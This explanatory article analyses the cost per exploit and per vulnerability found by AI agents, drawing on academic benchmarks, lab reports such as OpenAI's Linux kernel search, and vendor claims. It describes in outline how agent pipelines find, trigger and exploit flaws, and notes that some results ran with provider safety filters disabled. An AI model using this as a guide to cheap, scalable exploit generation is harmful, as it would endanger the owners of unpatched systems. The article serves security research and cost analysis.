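# Dollar cost per successful exploit or vulnerability found by AI agents

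## What a cost per exploit counts

The cost per exploit of an AI agent is the cost of running the agent divided by the number of working exploits it produces. Academic researchers, AI laboratories and security firms have published such figures since 2023, along with similar ones for agents that look for software flaws without attacking anything. The figures vary widely. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) reports $8.80 per exploit for flaws that already had a public description. In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* put the cost of finding and patching 948 Linux flaws at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,280 per flaw according to Kovacs (2026) in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws in OpenAI Research*. Both figures are charges for using a language model and exclude wages.

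### Vulnerability, proof of concept, exploit

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software should forbid, such as reading another user's files. A proof of concept shows that the flaw can be triggered, and is often just an input file that crashes the program. An exploit is working code or input that uses the vulnerability to do what the software should forbid, such as opening the other user's files or taking over the machine.

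*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) insists that these are different products, with different buyers and prices. A crash may give an attacker nothing to build on, and an exploit that works on a test machine may fail against a well-defended one, so it matters which of them a study counts. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on twelve parts of the Windows kernel (the core of the operating system). It accepted any crash that the agent's proof of concept caused through a genuine defect in those parts, and did not require an exploit. According to Kovacs, OpenAI's agents built exploits that gained root, which means full control of the machine.

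An agent's claim of a vulnerability is a candidate report. It becomes a validated finding once a person or an automatic test confirms that it is genuine and distinct from the others. Triage consists of checking reports, merging duplicates and ranking what remains before repairs begin. For some kinds of flaw, a crash checker automates part of this work. AddressSanitizer, for example, detects memory errors while a program runs.

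Security people also sort vulnerabilities by who knows about them. A one-day (or N-day) vulnerability is public but not yet patched on every system, since owners of the affected software may take weeks to install the repair. A zero-day vulnerability is unknown to the software's maintainers. This affects cost because an agent attacking a one-day can start from a description of the flaw, while an agent hunting zero-days has to find the flaw first. In their main experiment, Fang and colleagues gave their agent the text of each flaw's CVE, its entry in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities. Kim and colleagues told theirs the name and version of a Windows component but not where a flaw might be.

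Researchers cannot easily tell what a maintainer knows. Kim and colleagues counted a defect as a zero-day if its proof of concept still crashed a Windows version released nine months later. Such a crash is good evidence that the defect had not been fixed, but weaker evidence that nobody at Microsoft knew about it.

### Agents, runs and tokens

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, supplies the tools, instructions, memory and checks. Fang and colleagues wrote theirs in only 91 lines of code on top of an existing framework, and gave GPT-4 a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs. Kim and colleagues needed much more equipment, with two virtual machines for every attempt, a debugger, and a disassembler, which turns machine code into readable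 assembly code.

A run is one attempt by an agent at one target. It ends when the agent finishes, gives up, or hits a limit. Lu and Chen (2026), in *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, stopped each run after two hours, and Kim and colleagues set a limit of three million output tokens.

Tokens are what the model provider charges for. OpenAI defines them as small units of information that its models process and generate; in text, a token is usually a word or a piece of one. Input tokens are what the model reads and output tokens are what it writes, and output costs more. The price list in OpenAI's *Flagship models* has GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same two prices for that model. Programs reach these models through an API, or application programming interface, hence the name for the resulting bill:

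API cost = (input tokens × input price) + (output tokens × output price)

Fang and colleagues describe an average GPT-4 run that used 347,000 input tokens and 1,700 output tokens. GPT-4 then cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, so the run cost $3.52. Input tokens accounted for $3.47 of that, or nearly 99%, and output tokens for about 5 cents.

One reason, as Fang and colleagues point out, is that tools often return an entire web page or a long terminal log when the agent needs only a line or two. Another is that the model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold has to resend the whole history of the run at every step, as Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*. A log that the agent opened at step 3 is still in the input at step 50.

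Suppose an agent makes 50 calls, the history grows by 5,000 tokens at each one, and the model writes 500 tokens per call. The history ends up 250,000 tokens long, but because each call resends the whole history, the agent sends 5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 6,375,000 input tokens in total. At Astra's prices, the input costs $51 and the output costs $1. Doubling the number of calls would roughly quadruple the input.

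Providers soften this with caching. They store text that the model has already processed and charge much less when the same text comes round again. A full calculation then has four terms, which Park and colleagues write as

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

where R is the number of tokens the model rereads from the cache, W the number the provider newly stores there, U the input that bypasses the cache and O the output, each with its own price p. For Astra, OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens to store text for half an hour and 40 cents per million to reread it. If the cache never lapses, the imaginary run above stores 250,000 tokens for $2.50 and rereads 6,125,000 for $2.45. With the dollar of output it costs $5.95 instead of $52. That is a saving of about 89%, much the same as the 88.6% in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which covers one organisation's real coding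 sessions.

Even with these discounts, agents usually spend more on reading than on writing. Park and colleagues found that rereading alone accounted for up to 73% of the cost of long sessions. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that input cost more than output with caching on. Both studies covered ordinary programming. The closest evidence for vulnerability hunting comes from Lu and Chen, who sorted the tokens in 200 runs by activity and found that 43.1% went to locating and understanding code and 17.3% to reasoning about the flaw and how to trigger it.

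Two studies can do the same work with the same number of tokens and still report different API costs. Anthropic charges 20 cents per million tokens to reread cached input on Fable 5.2, half OpenAI's rate for Astra, although the two models' headline prices match. OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer can wait up to eight hours. Prices also change, so careful studies state the ones they used. *Aftershock* (2026), a study of Android exploits, lists its prices per million tokens: $5 for fresh input, 50 cents for cached input, $6.25 for storing input in the cache, and $30 for output.

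### Cost per success

Most runs in a hard task fail, and the customer pays for them anyway. Cost per success spreads the whole bill over the runs that worked. If N runs cost c dollars each on average and S of them succeed, total spending is N × c and the success rate is S / N. Dividing the spending by the successes gives

cost per success = total spending / number of successes = average cost per run / success rate

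If 100 runs cost $4 each and 20 succeed, the total cost is $400 and the cost per success is $20. This equals the cost per run divided by the success rate, or $4 divided by 0.2. Counting only the cost of a single successful run would give $4. Fang and colleagues used the same formula to get their headline figure of $8.80, dividing $3.52 per run by a success rate of 40%.

The average has to include every run because costs vary so much between runs. Bai and colleagues had coding agents attempt each problem four times. The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Agents also tended to spend more on problems that no model solved than on those that every model solved.

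The number of successes depends on what the researchers count as a success. Lu and Chen ran Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on ten tasks for a total of $21.43, including failures. Each task contained a known vulnerability, though the agent received no description of it. The agent crashed the vulnerable version of the program in eight tasks, at a cost of $2.68 per success. A stricter test of whether the agent hit the intended flaw is that its input crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. Only five tasks passed that test, which raises the cost to $4.29 per success.

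When agents search freely, a single run may find several vulnerabilities or none, so the success rate per run is not very informative. The cost per vulnerability can still be calculated by dividing total spending by the number of distinct vulnerabilities found.

### From first scan to shipped patch

For example, a small security firm might want to find and repair flaws in a volunteer-maintained, open-source library for converting image files. The firm's work would go through the following stages.

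| Stage | What happens | Who pays | Does the API cost cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | An engineer builds the scaffold and sets up the library with a crash checker | The firm, in wages | No |
| Scan | The agent reads code, tries inputs and files candidate reports | The firm, to the model provider | Yes |
| Test machines | The library runs, and crashes, on rented computers | The firm, to a cloud provider | No |
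| Checking | A checker reproduces the reports and merges duplicates | The firm, in wages | No, unless a model does the checking and the firm counts its tokens |
| Exploit writing | The agent tries to turn validated findings into exploits | The firm, to the model provider | Yes, if the firm counts these runs |
| Patch writing | The agent or an engineer drafts a repair | The firm, in tokens or wages | Only the tokens |
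| Review and release | A maintainer examines the patch, tests it and ships it | The maintainer, often in unpaid time | No |

Suppose the scan above consists of 100 runs at $4 each and produces 20 candidate reports, for an API cost of $20 per report. The checker finds that seven are duplicates and five come from mistakes in the test setup. That leaves eight validated findings and raises the API cost per finding to $50, with no further spending on the model. The firm then pays for 40 more runs at $4 each and gets two exploits. It could report $80 per exploit by counting only the $160 for the second batch, or equally $280 by including the first $400, since there would have been nothing to exploit without the scan.

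The cost of test machines is easy to overlook because it looks small. OpenAI rents out a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with 4 GB of memory for 12 cents per 20 minutes. At that price, a hundred two-hour runs would add $72 to the firm's $400. Pesoli and colleagues give such expenses a separate term in their formula for the cost of generating reports. Heavier targets need more machines. In the Windows experiments, each report was replayed on four fresh pairs of virtual machines, and a language model then judged whether the bug was valid and new. The $53,500 that Kim and colleagues report for all their agents' runs is the cost of tokens.

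Preparation is a different sort of expense because the firm can reuse the scaffold on its next project and amortise the cost over both. Full cost means the API cost plus the cost of labour, engineering, infrastructure and model access.

The work at the far end of the table is often unpaid. Pesoli and colleagues note that open-source maintainers bear much of the burden in hours that nobody bills for. Not every finding gets that far. In its work on 41 open-source projects, OpenAI counts 858 issues found, 263 patches written and 143 patches accepted by maintainers. Some of the other issues may still be waiting to be handled, so 143 out of 858 is not an acceptance rate. Still, for the same spending, the cost per accepted patch would be six times the cost per issue found.

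People who work with these figures disagree about what they show. Some consider the API cost the most informative figure and think it shows that exploits have become cheap, at a few dollars for a known flaw and little over a thousand for a new one in a major operating system. Others, including Pesoli and colleagues, put more weight on the time people spend checking reports, repairing the software and shipping the result, which most published figures leave out. Still others think the figures measure different things and should not be ranked against each other at all. Even the unit varies. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of the field, cites one study that reports the cost per solved practice challenge and another that reports the cost per exploited machine.

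## The case that exploits are cheap: tests on flaws the experimenters already knew

The view that exploits have become cheap rests largely on tests in which an experimenter installs a program with a known flaw and counts how often an agent breaks in. Because the experimenter knows the flaw, it is fairly easy to check whether an attempt succeeded. The cost comes from the model provider's bill.

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that one-day vulnerabilities, which are already public, cause much real-world harm. The published patch shows an attacker where the flaw is. Systems without the patch are protected by the time it takes to write an exploit, and an agent that can write an exploit overnight for a few dollars removes most of that protection.

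Heelan argues in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* that exploit writing also suits agents unusually well. A short program can check the result without human review, because an exploit either works or it doesn't. The agent can try many times on a private copy of the target, and a failed attempt costs little more than its tokens. Heelan thinks people should prepare for a near future in which how many exploits a group produces depends on how many tokens it can run through a model, and no longer on how many hackers it employs.

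### Prices from 2023 to 2025

In an early test, reported in *LLMs as Hackers* (2023), Happe, Kaplan and Cito built twelve virtual Linux machines with one weakness each, gave an agent an ordinary user's account and asked it to become root. The weaknesses were configuration mistakes, such as a root password left in a file, rather than bugs in a particular program. Many of them can be exploited with a single command once the agent has noticed the mistake.

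Happe and colleagues calculated their costs at July 2025 prices and singled out two set-ups as promising. Each used GPT-4-Turbo and solved eight of the twelve machines without hints. In one, the model kept a short running summary of its findings. Running it on all twelve machines cost $12.32, or $1.54 per success. In the other, the model reread its full command history at every step and could take twice as many steps. That cost $91.44, or $11.43 per success, about seven times as much. Nearly all of the difference came from input, which rose from about 725,000 tokens to 9.1 million.

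A much cheaper model, Llama 3 70B, lowered the cost to 28 cents per success, but it solved only three machines.

In 2024 a group at the University of Illinois around Daniel Kang published three studies with dollar figures that people still quote. The first, *LLM Agents can Autonomously Hack Websites* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, February 2024), tested a GPT-4 agent on 15 vulnerabilities that the researchers had set up on private test websites. The agent had a browser, a terminal and six public documents about web security. The researchers did not tell it which flaw to look for. It got five ten-minute attempts at each vulnerability and succeeded at least once on 11 of the 15. Overall, 42.7% of the attempts succeeded.

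An attempt cost $4.19 on average, and dividing that by the success rate of 0.427 gives $9.81 per success. The $4.19 is a weak estimate because Fang and colleagues measured it on only five runs, and agents' costs vary a lot. Success rates also differed widely between flaws. The agent exploited two of the flaws on every attempt, three on one attempt in five, and four on none. If every attempt cost $4.19, a successful exploit cost $4.19 for each of the two easiest flaws and about $21 for each of the three harder ones. No cost per success can be calculated for the last four, although the attempts on them still cost money.

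The $8.80 figure comes from the April study, for which Fang and colleagues collected 15 one-day vulnerabilities in open-source software, 14 from the CVE catalogue and one from an academic paper on databases. Hackers had used a form of that last one to do $50 million of damage to a cryptocurrency exchange. Eleven of the 15 became public after GPT-4's training data ended, so the model could not have memorised those. Given the CVE text, the agent exploited 13 of the 15 at least once in five tries. A single run cost $3.52 on average and succeeded 40% of the time, which works out to $8.80 per successful exploit.

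At the time, only GPT-4 could write such exploits. Fang and colleagues gave the same task to nine other models, and none of them exploited anything. Two widely used vulnerability scanners also failed. The choice of flaws probably helped the agent somewhat, since the researchers dropped any vulnerability they could not reproduce, in some cases because the CVE text was too vague. An attacker working through the whole catalogue would encounter many more flaws that are hard to reproduce.

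In June, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2024), from the same group, withheld the description and replaced the single agent with a team in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*. A planner explored the web application, a manager assigned the work, and six specialists each tried one kind of attack. "Zero-day" in the title means that the agents had no description of the flaw. All 14 flaws had public CVE entries, so they were one-days in the usual sense.

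The 2025 revision of the paper reports a cost of $4.39 per run and a success rate of 18%, or $24.39 per success. That is 2.8 times the cost per success with a description, although each run cost only about a quarter more. Zhu and colleagues also tried two open models, Llama 3.1 405B at 30 cents per run and Qwen 2.5 72B at $1.41, but neither produced an exploit.

None of these papers claims much precision. Fang and colleagues say their numbers are estimates meant only to highlight trends, and Zhu and colleagues say theirs do not reflect the full cost of a real attack. All three studies by the Illinois group also compare the agent's cost with a rough estimate of the cost of human labour, and find the agent cheaper.

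A larger test, *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), ran three kinds of agent on GPT-4o against 40 web vulnerabilities, all rated critical. Each agent got five attempts of up to 30 steps at each flaw. The average cost per attempt, including failures, ranged from $0.60 to $1.70 depending on the agent. The agents exploited up to 25% of the flaws when given a description and up to 13% without one.

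Zhu and colleagues don't give a cost per success for this benchmark, but a rough estimate is possible. With a description, an attempt cost between $0.70 and $1.70, so five attempts at each of the 40 flaws would cost between $140 and $340. If a quarter of the flaws were exploited, that is $14 to $34 per success. The paper's introduction gives 13% as the best result with a description, which would roughly double the cost per success.

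Setting up each vulnerable application in the benchmark and reproducing its exploit also usually took 5 to 24 person-hours. An attacker would not need to write the exploit twice but would still need a working copy of the target to practise on.

### Longer runs and harder targets in 2026

The Illinois group expected its costs to fall as models got cheaper, but list prices for the strongest models have not fallen much. At the rates OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra, the tokens in the $3.52 run would cost $2.84 before any discount for caching. Agents have changed more than prices have, and they now run far longer and attempt much harder exploits.

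Heelan tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on a flaw in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter. One of his own agents had found the flaw, and no public exploit for it existed. He asked the agents to exploit it in six scenarios, with different goals and different protections switched on. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens. Together they produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four, mostly in under an hour.

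A run on Opus 4.5 that used Heelan's full token limit cost about $30, or a dollar per million tokens. GPT-4's input tokens cost ten times as much in 2024. But Heelan's limit allowed about 86 times as many tokens as the average GPT-4 run, which cost $3.52, so a run could cost more even though tokens had become cheaper.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 went over the usual limit, needing 50 million tokens and just over three hours. The successful run cost about $50, but Heelan had four agents working at the same time and puts the true cost closer to $150. He gives no total for the whole experiment, so the average cost per exploit is unknown.

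Heelan is cautious about extending the result to larger programs, because the JavaScript interpreters in Chrome and Firefox have at least ten times as much code as QuickJS and are at least ten times as complex. The agents also got past protections by using gaps that human exploit writers already use, not by defeating any protection in a new and general way. He was impressed that he could keep buying solutions as the tasks got harder, until "the limiting factor was my budget, not the models."

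The Linux kernel is a much harder target than QuickJS. Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in the kernel from 2024 and 2025 and asked it to pick out the ones that looked exploitable. It chose 40, then tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user root access, using additional flaws if necessary. More than half of the attempts succeeded, with no human help after the first instruction.

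Carlini and colleagues describe two of the exploits in detail. The first started from a report by an automatic testing tool, took half a day and cost under $1,000 at API prices. That cost may not be typical, since they picked the two exploits to show what the model could do. They do not say what all 40 attempts cost, so we cannot calculate a cost per success. The API price also excludes the several days the researchers spent checking and writing up the two exploits. The first exploit needs a special permission that most well-secured machines do not grant.

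Another Anthropic test shows why better models can make exploits so much cheaper. Anthropic asked the older Claude Opus 4.6 to write exploits for flaws that it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine and that Mozilla had since patched. It succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, so each exploit cost at least a hundred times as much as an attempt. Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times in the same experiment, so each of its exploits would be far cheaper even if its attempts cost several times more.

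The most informative price comes from *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026). Heelan had asked AI companies to use a very large number of tokens on real, hard targets and publish the number of exploits, even if it was zero. *ExploitGym* comes fairly close to that. It has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the JavaScript engine in Chrome) and 193 in the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and a proof of concept that triggered it. The agent then had to build an exploit that ran unauthorised code, and prove that it worked by reading a secret that only such code could reach.

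Each agent had one attempt per task, with a two-hour limit. Mythos Preview produced 157 exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Wang and colleagues give no costs for Mythos Preview. For the other models, they estimate the average cost per task, both for solved tasks alone and for all 898. The last column divides the total cost of all 898 tasks by the number of exploits.

| Model | Exploits | Average cost, solved tasks | Average cost, all tasks | Cost per success |
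|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | $22.99 | $34.55 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | $12.20 | $25.43 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | $8.64 | $3.40 | $436 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | $8.56 | $9.02 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | $8.08 | $21.76 | $1,303 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | $3.75 | $6.39 | $1,435 |

GPT-5.5 cost the most per task but the least per exploit. When only solved tasks are counted, the ranking is almost reversed, and GLM-5.1 is the cheapest at $3.75. Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest average cost over all tasks because it often classified a flaw as not exploitable early and stopped.

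The $259 figure is mixed evidence for the view that exploits are cheap. It is nearly thirty times the $8.80 of 2024, but these targets were harder, and many were in code that people have attacked and defended for years. The figure may also be too high, because it includes the cost of GPT-5.5's attempts on all 898 flaws, some of which are probably impossible to exploit.

The definition of success also raises the cost per exploit. In 90 further tasks, GPT-5.5 obtained the secret through a different flaw from the one in the task, often a more powerful one nearby. Wang and colleagues did not count these, but an attacker would, and counting all 210 successes lowers the cost to about $148 each.

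But the agents also had an easier time than a real attacker would. The researchers ran the main test with standard protections off, including the one that randomises where a program's code and data sit in memory. They then switched these protections on and repeated the tasks each model had solved. GPT-5.5 succeeded again on 21 of its 120, and Mythos Preview on 45 of its 157. Dividing the full cost of GPT-5.5's first round by its 21 remaining exploits gives almost $1,500 each, before adding the cost of the second round.

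The results in the table also come from tests run without the safety filters that ordinary customers get. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched these off for approved researchers. With OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used any tools.

Two security vendors published much lower prices in 2026. Quantro reports 2,183 exploits for 3,029 CVEs at a median cost of $2.83. A minority of expensive cases can push the average well above the median. The median also differs from total spending divided by successes, so it can't be compared with the $259 without more information.

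Xint, the other vendor, tested a single flaw in V8. It first spent $350 and got no exploit. It later reported a cost of $43 for the same flaw, and then $4.24. All three stages together would cost about $397, most of it for the failed attempt. Both companies have a commercial reason to publish a striking number, and a result on one V8 flaw is weak evidence about others. Still, people who think exploits are cheap expect more drops like the one from $350 to $4.24.

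### What the description is worth

All these experiments gave the agent some kind of head start. Fang and colleagues measured the effect of theirs, the CVE text, by removing it. Without it, the share of flaws that GPT-4 exploited at least once in five tries fell from 87% to 7%, or from 13 flaws to one. The agent took nearly as many steps as before, averaging 21 per run instead of 24, so the runs probably cost about the same.

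The paper doesn't give a cost per success for the test without descriptions, but we can calculate a range. Five runs at each of 15 flaws, at $3.52 per run, cost $264. GPT-4 exploited one flaw, so between one and five runs succeeded. Each successful exploit therefore cost between $53 and $264, which is 6 to 30 times the $8.80 it cost with a description.

GPT-4 identified the right vulnerability in a third of the cases but exploited only one of those. The later team of agents did much better without descriptions, at $24.39 per success, so some of the gap came from a weak scaffold. However, the two sets of flaws were different, and the team attacked only web applications.

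Even an agent without a description of the flaw has an advantage in such a test, because the experimenter has made sure that there is something to find. In their website study, Fang and colleagues ran their agent on about 50 real websites, leaving out sites that looked safe and favouring old ones that seemed poorly maintained. The agent found one vulnerability. At $4.19 per run, running it once on each site would have cost about $210 for that one vulnerability, compared with $9.81 per success on the test sites, which were known to have a flaw.

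The 2026 experiments also leave out the cost of finding the flaw. Heelan's $50 excludes the earlier work of the agent that found the QuickJS flaw. ExploitGym's $259 is the cost of an exploit for a flaw that the agent could trigger from the start. These tests can measure the cost of turning a known flaw into an exploit, which is now low for many flaws.

The tests also had no defenders watching, so their costs cover only work that an attacker can do in private. Heelan points out that moving around inside someone else's network is different, because one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the operation.

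Measuring the cost of finding a new flaw requires other experiments, in which nobody knows beforehand whether the code contains one. That cost includes paying for the agents to read a great deal of code that has no flaws.

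## The case that bug-hunting is cheap: searches for flaws nobody knew

The most detailed cost figure for finding new flaws comes from a search of the Linux kernel that OpenAI reported on 4 November 2026. In a single run, its agents searched a selected part of the code and found 948 flaws that would let an ordinary user become root. They wrote working exploits for these flaws and drafted a patch for each. The API cost was $1,213,430.

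The cost of finding an unknown flaw is better evidence for the claim that AI has made bug-hunting cheap than the cost of exploiting a known one, because it includes the search. Companies and volunteers had also been looking for flaws in Linux for decades, so the easiest ones were probably gone.

### How the kernel search worked

In *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, Leong (2026) describes how OpenAI divided the work among agents with different jobs. Scout agents went through the source code and picked out the parts most worth auditing. They chose 5,034 areas, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI обнаружили 948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux* (2026), a Russian news report. These areas contained about 2.8 million lines of code, roughly 7% of the kernel.

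Analyst agents then read the chosen areas closely and wrote a candidate report whenever something looked wrong. Triage agents tried to trigger each reported flaw on an isolated virtual machine. If they succeeded, exploit agents tried to use the flaw to gain root access on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on. The last step was to draft a patch for a person to review.

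The analysts produced 2,308 candidate reports, just under one for every two areas they read. The triage agents reproduced 1,724 of these, or 75%. The other 584 may have been false alarms, or real flaws that the agents couldn't trigger.

The exploit agents then produced 1,169 working exploits that gave root access. Some used variants of the same flaw, so OpenAI compared the variants and the repairs they needed and counted 948 distinct flaws, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026). The agents also wrote 291 proofs of concept for flaws that leak private kernel information. If none of those flaws also gave root access, about 485 of the reproduced flaws led to neither a root exploit nor a proof of concept for a leak.

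One finding was in QEMU, the program that simulated the test machine, rather than in Linux. OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026) describes an agent whose attempts to trigger a kernel flaw kept crashing that machine. The agent traced the crashes to QEMU and reported that flaw as well. Another agent later wrote an exploit for it.

### One bill, four prices

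OpenAI published a count for every stage, so the same bill can be divided in four ways.

| What is counted | Number | API cost divided by that number |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate reports | 2,308 | $526 |
| Flaws reproduced on a test machine | 1,724 | $704 |
| Working exploits that give root access | 1,169 | $1,038 |
| Distinct flaws that give root access | 948 | $1,280 |

The highest of the four prices is nearly two and a half times the lowest, although all four come from the same work and the same spending. News reports have already confused two of them. OpenNET gives about $1,280 as the cost per exploit, but that is the cost per distinct flaw, and the cost per exploit was $1,038.

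The first three prices are also too high, because they include the cost of writing exploits and patches, which a candidate report doesn't need. If OpenAI had stopped once it had its 2,308 reports, each would have cost less than $526. Even the $1,280 includes a patch, which only a defender would want. We would need to know how much of the bill went on patches to work out what an attacker would have paid.

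The Russian report gives an average cost of $359 for developing a successful exploit. If that average includes failed attempts, exploit writing cost between $340,000 and $420,000 in total, depending on whether OpenAI averaged over 948 flaws or 1,169 exploits. That is roughly a third of the bill. The rest, about $800,000 to $870,000, paid for finding flaws, reproducing them and writing patches. If the average covers only successful attempts, exploit writing took a larger share.

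The $359 figure is the most comparable to the prices in tests on known flaws, because the agents started from a flaw they could already trigger. In ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 spent $259 per exploit with the standard protections off, and almost $1,500 per exploit that still worked with them on. The kernel agents seem to have done much better than that, but they had 1,724 flaws and could succeed by exploiting the easier ones, whereas ExploitGym had a fixed set of tasks in three kinds of software.

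The cost per exploit would be much higher under a stricter definition of success. OpenNET reports that OpenAI also tried its exploits in the setup for Google's kernelCTF, a competition in which people attack a hardened version of Linux that exposes less of the kernel to ordinary users. Only 21 of the root exploits worked there, along with 25 exploits that leaked information. Dividing the whole bill by the 21 working root exploits gives about $57,800 each.

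The agents spent most of the money on flaws that a hardened system doesn't expose, so that figure isn't a fair price for an exploit against one. A search aimed at the hardened version from the start would read different code. Still, 21 is a lot by the standards of the competition, where entrants demonstrated 26 root exploits in all of 2026, but it is only about 2% of the 948. Someone who runs a well-hardened server therefore has less to fear from this search than the headline number suggests.

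### The July run

OpenAI had searched the kernel once before, in July 2026, with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Radar Digital, that run found and exploited 166 distinct flaws for $513,690, or about $3,094 each. The October run cost 2.4 times as much but found 5.7 times as many flaws, so its cost per flaw was 59% lower.

The newer model is the most obvious reason. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), OpenAI says it used the same research harness both times. Linux developers also had three more months to fix flaws before the October run, which should have made new flaws harder to find.

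Sources disagree about which model OpenAI used in October. OpenNET names GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Cyber. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI, in its announcement of GPT-6 Cyber, credits that model with the 1,724 reproduced flaws and the 948 exploited ones. The announcement is the better source, since OpenAI wrote it.

But the model may not explain the whole difference. The price per flaw also depends on how much code each run covered, how long the agents could work on each area and what a token cost. A bigger budget could raise the average cost by letting agents try harder on difficult flaws, or lower it by letting them read promising code that the July run never reached.

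The two runs may also have found some of the same flaws. If the developers had fixed none of July's 166 flaws by October and the new model found all of them again, the October run added only 782 flaws, at about $1,550 each. The true number of repeats is probably lower, so each additional flaw cost between $1,280 and $1,550.

Two runs are too few to predict what a third would cost. A better model might lower the cost again. But the scouts were supposed to choose the most promising 7% of the kernel, so an agent searching the other 93% would probably have to read more code to find each flaw. Fixing the flaws already found would also leave fewer in the code that the agents searched first.

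### What happened to the 948 flaws

The agents drafted 948 patches, but only 61 of the flaws had a fix in the kernel by the end of the run and the analysis that followed, which together took ten days. Developers were preparing fixes for another 43 and discussing 299 in public. Some press coverage gave the impression that OpenAI had fixed the flaws. Leong wrote that the experiment "found and fixed" nearly 1,000 of them, and Fadilpašić (2026) has a similar headline, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

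OpenAI had by then sent the maintainers hundreds of reports and patches, starting with the most serious. OpenNET says a person checked every exploit and patch, but according to Radar Digital, OpenAI's researchers still have to review results before forwarding them. The other Russian report also describes the remaining patches as under review. An ongoing review fits better with the gradual release of the patches.

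It is also unclear how many of these flaws were new. The 61 fixes and 299 discussions include work by other researchers and developers that had nothing to do with OpenAI, and other people had evidently found some of the same flaws.

Of the 948 flaws that OpenAI's agents found, developers had fixed, were fixing or were discussing 403. If other people had found all 403 independently, the agents found 545 flaws that nobody else was publicly working on, at about $2,230 each. If OpenAI's own reports had prompted all of the fixes and discussions, all 948 count and the cost stays at $1,280 each. The true cost is somewhere between these figures, which is still low for a new way to take over a Linux machine.

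Bot Mutiny points out that all of these counts come from OpenAI's own tests. Outside evidence is better for the same model's work on Firefox, where it found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classified as high severity. Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. This makes it more believable that the model finds serious flaws in large, well-tested programs, but it doesn't confirm the number or cost of the Linux flaws.

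### Two searches of FFmpeg

Two companies have published what they spent searching for flaws in FFmpeg, an open-source library that many programs use to read and convert video and audio. Anthropic ran Claude Mythos Preview over the code several hundred times for about $10,000 in total, or a few tens of dollars per run. In *21 Zero-Days in FFmpeg*, the security company depthfirst reported finding 21 zero-day vulnerabilities in a later search with its own agent. That search cost about $1,000, or $48 per vulnerability.

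Anthropic's $10,000 covered a whole campaign, and a campaign can cost more simply because it runs longer or finds more flaws. The difference in cost therefore doesn't show that depthfirst's agent was ten times cheaper. Anthropic would have needed to find 210 flaws to match depthfirst's cost per flaw. If it found fewer, it paid more for each, but that might still have been good value if the flaws were more severe.

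A simple count of flaws doesn't measure their severity. A flaw in a library like FFmpeg might only crash a program that opens a damaged video file, or it might let an attacker run their own code on someone else's computer.

Daily Security Review's *AI Agent Finds 21 FFmpeg Zero-Days Including Unauthenticated RCE* says that each of the 21 flaws depthfirst found came with an input that reproduces it. It says one of them lets an attacker run code on a vulnerable machine by sending a single network packet, with no password. The whole search cost about $1,000, which is $48 per flaw for someone who wanted to fix every memory error in the library. A buyer who wanted only flaws that allow this kind of remote attack would have spent the full $1,000 to get one.

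A proper comparison would need severity ratings made in the same way for both sets of flaws, and neither company breaks down its costs by severity. So there is no good reason to think that the two sets were equally serious or that Anthropic's were more serious.

depthfirst's agent searched FFmpeg after Google and Anthropic had both examined it intensively, and it still found 21 flaws for about $1,000. If the earlier searches had found all the flaws that were cheap to find, this one should have cost much more. In other software, many of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview found were ten or twenty years old, and one in the operating system OpenBSD was 27. Old code can evidently hold many flaws that people have missed and that an agent can find at moderate cost.

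But like Quantro and Xint, depthfirst has a commercial reason to publish a striking number. A company that searched ten libraries and found little in nine of them might well publish only the tenth result. We can't tell how typical $48 is without knowing what depthfirst's other searches cost and found.

### Cheap models and a strict check

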